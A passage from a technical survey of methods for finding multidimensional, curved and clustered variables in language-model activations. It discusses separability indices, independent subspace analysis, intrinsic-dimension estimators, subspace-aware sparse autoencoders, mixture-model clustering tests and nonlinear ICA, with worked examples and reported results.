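- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
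- **Mixture:** the values come from two distributions that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

The probabilities refer only to tokens on which the variable is active. A variable is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift can split it in either way.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Let y be the variable's vector of coordinates. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation leaves between the two parts:

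S(y) = min I(a; b).

A value near zero means that the variable splits into independent parts. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of active tokens that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface):

M_ε(y) = max over v and c of P(|v·y + c| < ε√E[(v·y + c)²]).

A high index suggests a mixture. For the ideal week with ε = 0.1, no line passes close enough to more than two of the seven points, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29. If each day had its own perpendicular axis instead, six of the seven days would be zero on the Monday axis, and the index would be 6/7, or 0.86.

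In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues estimate S by trying 1,000 angles and sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid at each one. They find M by gradient descent. Both indices depend only on the shape of the distribution, so they can be misleading. Four seasons at equal angles on a circle would count as separable, because after a 45° turn their four points are the four combinations of two independent two-valued variables. A Gaussian cloud also counts as separable, no matter how the network uses it.

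### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues clustered SAE atoms by cosine similarity to find candidate subspaces. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two atoms for one variable, so it tends to learn many atoms with similar directions for a plane, and these fall into the same cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from each cluster's atoms alone, ran PCA on the result and averaged the indices over planes formed by consecutive principal components.

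"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" ranked 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 by S × (1 − M), where S is the separability index and M is the mixture index. Three clusters had already been picked out by eye. Of these, days came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices put months 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the variable was active, which makes the full shape closer to a cone.

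Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a clean circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

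The researchers found few other multidimensional variables that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such variables are rare, have more than two dimensions, are missed by the clustering, or are hard to name.

### Independent subspace analysis

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) extends ICA from single variables to groups of coordinates. It assumes that the groups are independent of one another, while coordinates in the same group may be dependent. In the ideal week, for example, the two coordinates satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1, so they belong in the same group.

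Uniqueness requires every group to be irreducible, meaning it can't be split into independent parts. Without this condition, three independent variables could form the groups {1, 2} and {3} or {1} and {2, 3}, and both would be valid. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the condition makes the groups identifiable. As in ordinary ICA, two separate Gaussian variables could still rotate into each other. Many earlier methods also required all groups to be the same size, but there is no reason to expect this in a network. Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* removed that requirement by using irreducible components.

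Even when the grouping is unique, the axes inside each group remain undetermined. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* explains that, after whitening, independent subspace analysis (ISA) identifies the groups only up to their order and a rotation within each one. An analyst can therefore use ISA to find the plane that represents the day of the week, but not to choose a pair of axes within it.

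*Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, under a condition on the entropies of mixtures within each group, the ISA solution is the ordinary ICA solution with its outputs sorted into groups. A continuous circle meets the condition because all its projections have the same entropy. To form the groups, the analyst has to find which outputs depend on each other, for example by correlating their squares.

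ISA and the tests of Engels and colleagues can give different results for sparse variables. Suppose latitude and longitude are independent on place names and zero on all other tokens. The separability index covers only the place names, so it splits the coordinates into two variables. ISA covers all tokens, and the shared zeros make the coordinates dependent, so it keeps them as one group. Analysts should therefore state which tokens a test of independence includes.

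### Estimating intrinsic dimension

ISA and the irreducibility tests describe linear subspaces. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, which estimates the dimension of a curved shape using only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂.

Consider a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. If the density is roughly constant, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball. In m dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor μ has a fraction μ^(−m) of the volume, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ^(−m). Writing F(μ) for the share of points whose ratio is at most μ gives

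m = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

The density cancels out, which is why the method tolerates data that are denser in some regions than in others.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.12, 1.29, 1.58, 2.24 and 4.10. The largest ratio has F = 1, which makes the logarithm infinite, so we leave it out.

| Ratio μ | F(μ) | log μ | −log(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.29 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
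| 1.58 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 2.24 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.61 |

The last column is about twice the one before it, so a line through the origin has a slope of 2, which is the estimated dimension. A real estimate needs far more points, especially in high dimensions, where the ratios cluster just above 1. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in twenty.

### How noise and sample size bias the estimate

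Noise adds dimensions at small scales. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimated dimension was two. With very few points, the estimate fell towards one. With more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. A larger sample can therefore move the estimate away from the dimension of interest.

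One recommended check is to repeat the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and look for a plateau. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gride, an estimator that changes the scale by using more distant neighbours. Gride is less sensitive to noise and can trace how the dimension changes with distance.

Sharp boundaries and heavy tails in the data also cause bias. The sharp boundaries of a cube made TwoNN overestimate its dimension. Heavy tails can cause larger errors, because a few isolated points have very large ratios. For 2,500 heavy-tailed points in 20 dimensions, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 6.05. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and Facco and colleagues adopted that step as standard. In language models, repeated text can give two tokens identical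 activations, which makes r₁ zero and the ratio undefined.

TwoNN can mislead when a variable is discrete. If activations for the seven days of the week form seven tight clusters around a circle, the two nearest neighbours of a Monday activation are almost always other Monday activations. TwoNN then estimates the dimension of the scatter within each cluster and doesn't detect the circle.

### Why a low estimate is weak evidence

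A projection onto any single direction has an intrinsic dimension of at most one, and a projection onto a random plane has at most two. Estimates of intrinsic dimension also do not distinguish one two-dimensional variable from two separate one-dimensional variables, since the estimate is two in both cases.

The choice of prompts can also make the estimated dimension low. If prompts differ only in one smoothly changing quantity, their activations trace a curve even in an untrained network. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the dimension at the last token of multiple-choice prompts in 28 models. In the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, the dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. The peak was often near the layer where the model's answer became readable. These estimates describe how a whole layer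 varies over one kind of prompt and do not identify any particular variable.

A more informative test compares the candidate subspace with random subspaces of the same size. If the activations as a whole have a high intrinsic dimension, their projections onto random six-dimensional subspaces should have an estimated dimension of around six. If the estimate for a six-dimensional candidate is close to one on the same tokens, the candidate has structure that the random subspaces lack. The test cannot establish that the model uses this structure.

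### The geometry that each type of SAE assumes

Whether an SAE can represent a variable cleanly depends on how its encoder selects the active atoms. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space where each atom can be active and, from these regions, the arrangement of concepts that each type of SAE assumes.

| SAE | Where an atom is active | What this assumes about concepts | Allows different dimensions? |
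|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | The same | Yes |
| TopK | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension | No |

A ReLU atom's flat boundary limits which ranges of an ordered quantity it can isolate. If ages lay along a straight line, the boundary would cut the line into only two pieces, so no single atom could be active only for people in their thirties. On a circle, a flat boundary can cut off any short arc. TopK is limited because it keeps a fixed number of atoms active, while one concept may need a single direction and another six.

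In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. Their own SAE, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed. If one type of SAE finds no atom for a variable, the activations may still represent the variable in a form that the encoder can't isolate.

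### Why single-direction atoms split a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many atoms a multidimensional variable requires. Suppose its values have length t and fill at least a small patch of directions in an m-dimensional subspace. If an SAE may use only k < m atoms for it at a time, reducing the worst error to ε takes at least

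C(t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For a full circle with one active atom, an error of 10% of the radius takes 16 atoms and an error of 1% takes 158, even if values may be negative. With two active atoms, two perpendicular directions would be enough.

Even when two atoms can be active at once, a penalty on the total size of the values encourages splitting, because the penalty is lower for one aligned atom than for two. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss when values are spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is moderate. The proof does not cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

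*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved variable. A fixed group of atoms can span the subspace containing the curve, or separate atoms can mark different places along it. Dalili and Mahdavi note that trained language-model SAEs instead fragment the variable across redundant atoms.

### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, replaces each atom with a group of r directions. It keeps the s groups with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each active group counts once toward this limit, however many of its directions are used. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded directions, so a group's effective dimension can fall below r.

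This objective provably has the right optimum in a simple case, where the data contain one variable spread evenly over a sphere in m ≥ 2 dimensions. If r is at least m, one group is active at a time and the penalty is small enough, every best solution uses a single group that spans exactly the right subspace. Recovery from a mixture of several variables is left to future work.

One experiment on GPT-2 Small compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs of 24,576 atoms. Each had about 120 active values per token.

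| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, full (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% for the best |
| Identifying which member of a family is present, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% for the best |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

SASA therefore keeps related values together but reconstructs somewhat less accurately. Its groups are also harder to describe in words, perhaps because each one covers several related values. As with ISA, finding the subspace does not identify meaningful axes inside it.

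In the same paper, Dalili and Mahdavi also tested, without using SASA, whether activations have local low-dimensional structure. They divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional PCA to each. This simple mixture of local subspaces explained 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA.

The comparison gives the local model an advantage. It could combine up to 16 local subspaces, which also gives 256 dimensions, but it ​chose them separately for each token from a stock of 4,096 directions, which would help somewhat even on Gaussian data with no local structure. Running both methods on Gaussian data with the same covariance would indicate how much of the 9.5-point gap reflects real structure.

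### Neighbour distance minimisation

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. They assume that a network's variables form groups, such as all possible previous tokens, in which only one member is active at a time. If so, activations in the correct subspace lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. A subspace that mixes parts of two groups contains many more combinations of members, so its activations are further apart.

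Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), works as follows:

1. Rotate the activations and divide the new coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block.
3. Estimate the mutual information between blocks, and merge two blocks if it is above a threshold.
4. Continue until no pair is above the threshold.

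Distances to nearest neighbours also roughly measure entropy. As in ICA, a rotation that lowers the entropy of the parts makes them less dependent, so NDM has much the same aim as ISA. In a toy model with 40 variables in two groups, represented in only 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, using circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. They changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token, transferred the resulting activation one subspace at a time, and measured how the effect was distributed across subspaces. A Gini coefficient near 1 means that one subspace carries nearly all the effect, while 0 means that all subspaces contribute equally. NDM averaged 0.71, with individual scores from 0.38 to 0.90, compared with averages of 0.56 for subspaces built from clustered SAE atoms and 0.21 for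 a random rotation. Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using these same tests, so its average may be somewhat inflated.

NDM was also applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that contradict a fact stored in the model. One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of stored knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the use of the prompt. NDM can't isolate a variable as small as a two-dimensional circle, because its blocks start with at least 32 dimensions and can only grow. It also forces the subspaces to be perpendicular, which rules out superposition between them.

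### Bilinear autoencoders

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses an autoencoder in which each value is a product of two projections of the activation f, (l·f)(r·f). The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the activation's entries. Sums of these values can describe curved shapes directly. For example, f₁² + f₂² is constant on a circle centered at the origin in the first two coordinates.

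Dooms and Gauderis find groups of values that belong together by passing the values through a narrower layer and looking for strong interactions in its weights. They combine ten values from a group into one quadratic function, whose main eigenvectors give a three-dimensional subspace. This step needs only the autoencoder's weights, but training the autoencoder and plotting the results require activations.

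Of about 50 candidates inspected from Qwen3-0.6B, roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. One arranged the first digits of years in an off-centre circle. The shapes were judged by eye and causal tests were left to future work, so it is unclear whether the model uses these structures. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced reconstructions that were more than 99% similar overall, but this does not establish that individual values match.

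### How a model counts characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence for a curved variable because it traces how a model computes with the variable. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

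Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components accounted for 95% of their variance. The count therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of about six. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985 even though it does not lie along one direction. Ten dictionary features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. If the counts lay on a straight line, a feature with a flat activation boundary could not be active only over a middle range like this one.

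The twisting shape is not itself evidence of counting, because similar ripples appeared in a simple model when the researchers compressed points that were similar only to their neighbours into five dimensions. The interventions are more convincing. Removing the subspace substantially increased the language model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the researchers changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for the true count with that for another count, only within the six dimensions.

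Certain attention heads use the curve to compare the current count with the width of an earlier line by taking a dot product. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest just before the line is full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

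One direction would not be enough, because the dot product would be the count multiplied by the width, which rises steadily and has no peak near the end of the line. A single direction would also have to fit 150 distinguishable values, so either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the largest values would be very large. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct using vectors of similar length.

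Gurnee and colleagues could average activations by character count because they knew which quantity to look for. They had first found the relevant features with an unsupervised dictionary. They caution that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and becomes difficult when a variable has no obvious parameter.

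## Testing for clusters

The character count varies smoothly along its curve, but other variables may take only discrete values. Activations for French and English text, for example, might occupy two distinct regions. The variable's value would then depend on which region an activation falls into, not on how far it lies along a direction.

A mixture model describes activations in this way. It assumes that each activation comes from one of K clusters, where cluster k supplies a share π_k of the tokens and has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance C_k:

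p(f) = π₁N(f; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, C_K)

A cluster's mean μ_k is a location, so doubling it usually gives a point outside the cluster's region, unlike doubling an atom's value, which gives more of the same variable.

### When a mixture is identifiable

Finite Gaussian mixtures are identifiable up to the numbering of the clusters if the clusters are distinct and have positive weights. *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2019) includes a proof of this classical result. In one dimension, the density far to the right comes almost entirely from the cluster with the largest variance or, if several tie, from the one among them with the largest mean. Two mixtures with the same density must therefore share that cluster and its weight. Subtracting it from both and repeating the argument shows that the remaining clusters also match.

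The result depends on the shape of the clusters. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) notes that it fails for binomial distributions. If half of a set of coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, one toss of a randomly chosen coin is heads half the time, as with fair coins. The result also fails for uniform distributions, since an equal mixture of one on [0, 1] and one on [1, 2] is uniform on [0, 2].

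Even for Gaussian mixtures, the theorem identifies the regions but not any special axes inside them.

### Why the number of clusters is harder

Real clusters are never exactly Gaussian, which matters most when counting them. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, study a Bayesian analysis that assigns a probability to each possible number of clusters, K. As data accumulate, the probability concentrates on the true number if the assumed cluster shape is correct, but if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of every fixed K tends to zero, because the model keeps adding clusters to correct the remaining errors. Setting a maximum K doesn't help, since the estimate then typically settles there.

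In two gene-expression datasets, Cai and colleagues found that the estimated number of clusters looked settled at any given sample size but grew as the sample grew. An analyst who reports that a layer has 8,000 clusters should therefore check whether twice as many tokens would give the same number.

### Why kurtosis is not enough

Suppose that a projection has two clusters, each with variance one, whose centres are a distance Δ apart, and that the smaller cluster contains a share p of the tokens. Its excess kurtosis is

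κ = p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)]Δ⁴ / [1 + p(1 − p)Δ²]².

The sign depends only on p. The value is negative when the clusters are equal in size and positive when one is rare. A sparse graded variable also gives a positive value.

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal clusters centred at ±2 | −1.28 | 2 |
| Equal clusters centred at ±1 | −0.50 | 1 |
| A cluster of 21% of tokens, far from the rest | about 0 | 2 |
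| A cluster of 1% of tokens, 10 standard deviations from the rest | 23.5 | 2 |
| A graded variable: zero on 77% of tokens, exponentially distributed on the rest | 23.5 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same excess kurtosis, but only the first of them has a gap in its values.

### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test looks for more than one peak. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) gives the formula. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, the dip is the distance from F to the nearest single-peaked distribution G:

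Dip(F) = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The usual threshold comes from samples of a uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore the single-peaked case hardest to distinguish from a distribution with several peaks. At the 5% level, the threshold is roughly 0.47/√n for n independent tokens.

Equal clusters at ±2 have a dip of about 0.046, so a few hundred tokens are enough to detect them. A cluster containing 1% of tokens has a dip below 0.005 no matter how far away it is, so the test needs at least 9,000 tokens to detect it. The test can't detect clusters at ±1 at any sample size, because they overlap so much that they form a single peak.

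*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) compares the dip test with a common alternative on generated datasets. The alternative fits one Gaussian and then two, and selects two if they improve the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by more than 10. The BIC penalises extra parameters.

| Datasets | Dip test found more than one peak | BIC preferred two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
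| 12,000 with a graded response | 0 | 5,577 |
| 600 with two states | 18 | 412 |

The dip test gave no false positives but missed 97% of the two-state datasets. BIC detected most of those, but it also selected two clusters in 46% of the graded datasets. All of these false positives came from settings with skewed responses or differences between test items, where a second Gaussian improved the fit even though there was no second state.

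### Held-out likelihood

Comparing likelihoods on fresh data is more sensitive than looking for peaks. The ordinary likelihood ratio, which fits and compares both models on the same tokens, has no standard threshold here, because the usual theory does not apply when the second cluster can have zero weight and therefore any mean. If the clusters may have different variances, the likelihood can also be made infinite by centering one cluster on a single data point and shrinking its variance (reviewed in Shi and Drton, 2024, *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*).

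Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, avoid both problems by splitting the data:

1. Fit the mixture to one half of the tokens.
2. Fit a single Gaussian to the other half, which gives it that half's own mean and covariance.
3. Compute how many times more probable the second half is under the mixture than under the single Gaussian.
4. Reject the single Gaussian at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 20.

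If a single Gaussian generated the data, the ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. For equal clusters at ±2, the log of the ratio grows by about 0.17 per token, so a few dozen test tokens are enough for the ratio to exceed 20 once the mixture is well estimated. Shi and Drton prove that, for a simple Gaussian mixture, splitting the data does not slow the rate at which the smallest detectable signal shrinks as the sample grows.

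But a rejection means only that the data are not Gaussian. The test would also reject a single Gaussian for the graded variable in the last row of the kurtosis table, because two Gaussians, one narrow and one wide, fit it better than one. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, show the same problem in SigClust, a widely used clustering test that assumes that data without clusters are Gaussian. On data from one heavy-tailed distribution, SigClust reported clusters far too often, while their dip tests kept to the intended error rate. The mixture should therefore also fit the held-out tokens better than a single-peaked distribution with heavy tails, to distinguish a cluster from a sparse graded variable.

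### Finding the direction to test

The dip test needs a single number per token, so the analyst must first choose a direction. Guo and Shah run k-means with two clusters on half of the data, alternately assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. They then project the other half onto the line joining the two centres and apply the dip test there. The second half was not used to choose the direction, so the search cannot create a false gap in it. Different splits can give different results, so Guo and Shah also developed a way to combine many of them.

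In *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026), Tolkowsky, Meidler and Zuk find candidate directions without first clustering the data. They simulate a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its density, so it rarely crosses the sparse gaps between clusters. The candidates are the directions in which the walk's position changes most slowly. A long, single-peaked Gaussian also produces slow directions, so a candidate must also pass a test for multiple peaks. They tested the method on image-generator outputs and molecular simulations, not language-model activations.

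A network may use a variable's exact value even when a gap divides the values into categories. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), on–off versions of eight neurons were about as good as the neurons' exact values at predicting whether a layer would treat a token strongly nonlinearly (79.2% against 78.8%). But the exact values better predicted the size of the layer's output, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22. The paper therefore suggests that the same neurons can carry both a category and an amount.

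### Mixtures of factor analysers

A full Gaussian for every region would need too many parameters, since a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has over eight million distinct entries. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which gives each region only a few directions of variation. An activation in region k is

f = μ_k + W_k z + ε,  C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

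The R columns of W_k span the region's local subspace, z contains R independent standard Gaussian values, and ε is noise with a diagonal covariance Ψ that all regions share. Any rotation of the columns of W_k leaves C_k unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful. The method decomposes an activation by calculating the probability that it belongs to each region and then estimating its position z within the region.

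They trained twelve MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with R = 10, and was trained on 100 million activations from the Pile. They used K-means to set the starting centres, then maximised the likelihood by gradient descent.

Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others a single word, such as "National" in different contexts. Narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew, especially in Gemma, while Llama's regions remained mostly broad even at 32,000. Broad concepts often spread over several neighbouring regions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, according to a language-model judge.

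Shafran and colleagues also estimated how much of each decomposition was interpretable in context, weighting parts by size. The average was 96% for the MFAs and 29% for public SAEs. These figures are not directly comparable, because an MFA decomposition usually has only two parts to judge, a centre and an offset, and the annotators judged the offset by its neighbours within the region, whereas SAE atoms had to match existing written descriptions.

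### Localisation results

The localisation tests measure whether changing selected parts of a decomposition changes one variable in the model's computation as intended. Three tasks involve facts about places, and the fourth involves the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised step selects the relevant parts, whereas DAS, the strongest competitor, uses supervision to learn the directions. The figures are percentages.

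| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
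| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task, but it had an advantage because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, small MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training prompts and reported the best settings.

The results also provide only weak evidence that regions are the right units. On the three place tasks, a single factor analyser, which has only one region, did as well as MFA. On answer position, it scored only about 35% in both models. But PCA, which doesn't divide the space into regions either, came close to MFA in Gemma and beat it in Llama, so the single analyser may have scored low because it had too few dimensions.

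### Steering results

To steer a model towards region k, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to the region's centre, f′ = (1 − α)f + αμ_k. They sampled 250 centres or SAE atoms for each setting, generated continuations of "I think that" at 15 strengths, and had a language model rate each continuation for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. For each centre or atom, they used the score from its best strength.

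MFA's median score was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. The gains came from stronger expression of the concept, since fluency was usually slightly lower. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both MFA and the SAEs.

A further test on Gemma supports treating a centre as a location. Adding the centre to the activation, as one would add an atom, instead of moving the activation towards it cut the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. But moving towards the average activation of texts about sleep might make the model more likely to write about sleep even if no gap separates those texts from others. Steering with k-means centres, or with averages of arbitrary neighbourhoods, would help to test whether the effect depends on such a gap.

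Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA's reconstruction error, so the local subspaces capture real variation. The largest MFAs reconstructed activations better than the SAEs at two of the four layers and worse at the other two.

### Clusters of dictionary atoms

A cluster of activations is a group of tokens. One can also group variables by clustering the atoms of a dictionary, as Engels and colleagues did to find the circles for days and months.

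Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether atoms that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE atoms in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the atoms by co-occurrence alone, using the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on-off variables. When they divided the atoms into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split mainly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

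The agreement between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above its level after random relabelling. A classifier could also predict an atom's group from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Figures this large rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the match is. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because SAE training pulls atoms towards the directions in which activations vary most. An SAE trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance would be a stricter control.

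At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms such as man : woman :: king : queen by clustering the differences between atoms, and found mostly noise. Differences between the model's own early activations were also noisy, partly because their largest component tracked word length. Linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate labelled groups, made the clusters much tighter. Because the method optimises for tight, well-separated clusters, the improvement needs checking on word pairs not used in the fit.

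They also compared the entropy of the whole cloud of atoms with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. They describe the atoms as most clustered in the middle layers, but the entropy gap they report is smallest there, which by their own definition would mean less clustering.

### How false clusters arise

K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the data contain none. Applied to a standard Gaussian with K = 2, it splits the data at zero, with centres at −0.80 and 0.80. The centres are 2.6 within-cluster standard deviations apart, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that differences between clusters, and even apparent multiple peaks, can be produced by the clustering itself. Testing for a difference between the two halves on the same data would therefore give a small p-value that is not evidence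 of two clusters.

Other clusters are real but uninteresting. The unusual activations at the first token of a text can form their own distant cluster, and many of Gemma's narrow MFA regions mainly track which word is present. One check is to repeat the clustering on occurrences of a single word, such as "bank", to see whether any groups remain. Another is to look for clusters that contain different words with the same role. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports such groups in Pythia-14M, including one for "However", "Thus" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence. Its clusters are based on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the model respond to small changes in the data, so they don't show that activations cluster the same way.

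Clusters can also mainly reflect position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that inserted a concept's direction into a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt. In all three models tested, the activations at the final token formed ten clusters from a certain layer onwards, one for each insertion position rather than one for each concept. In Llama, the clusters partly mixed again by the last layer. Position was the variable of interest in that study, but in ordinary text an analyst can compare clusters with token positions to see whether one predicts the other.

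Continuous variables cause the most trouble, because a clustering method cuts them into pieces that can each have a sensible label. On an evenly filled circle, k-means with K = 7 returns seven equal arcs, and rotating all the boundaries together gives an equally good answer. The dip test can also mislead, because a circle projected onto any line through its centre has two peaks, one at each end, even though the circle has no gaps. When PCA suggests a ring, computing each token's angle and looking for gaps is a better test.

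## Identifying variables that are dependent or nonlinearly mixed

The angle of an activation on a ring is a nonlinear function of its coordinates, so no single linear projection can recover it. An analyst could train a neural network to find nonlinear functions of the activations whose outputs are independent, which is a nonlinear version of ICA. But many different sets of nonlinear functions can produce independent outputs, so independence alone doesn't identify the original variables. Independence is also the wrong criterion when the variables cause one another, even if they are mixed linearly. Research on causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables and the causal links between them, examines what extra information can solve these problems.

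### Independent outputs from any data

The mathematician Georges Darmois described the basic construction in 1952. For two coordinates x₁ and x₂ of an activation, define

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Here u₁ is the rank of x₁ among all tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u₂ is the rank of x₂ among tokens with the same x₁. Whatever x₁ is, u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of u₁.

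For example, let x₁ and x₂ be standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Then u₁ = Φ(x₁) and u₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6) are independent, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. They map the activation (1, 1) to (0.84, 0.63). Starting with x₂ instead gives a different independent pair, which maps the same activation to 0.84 for x₂ and 0.63 for x₁. If independence were the only criterion, either x₁ or x₂ could count as an independent component, even though they are strongly correlated. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd.

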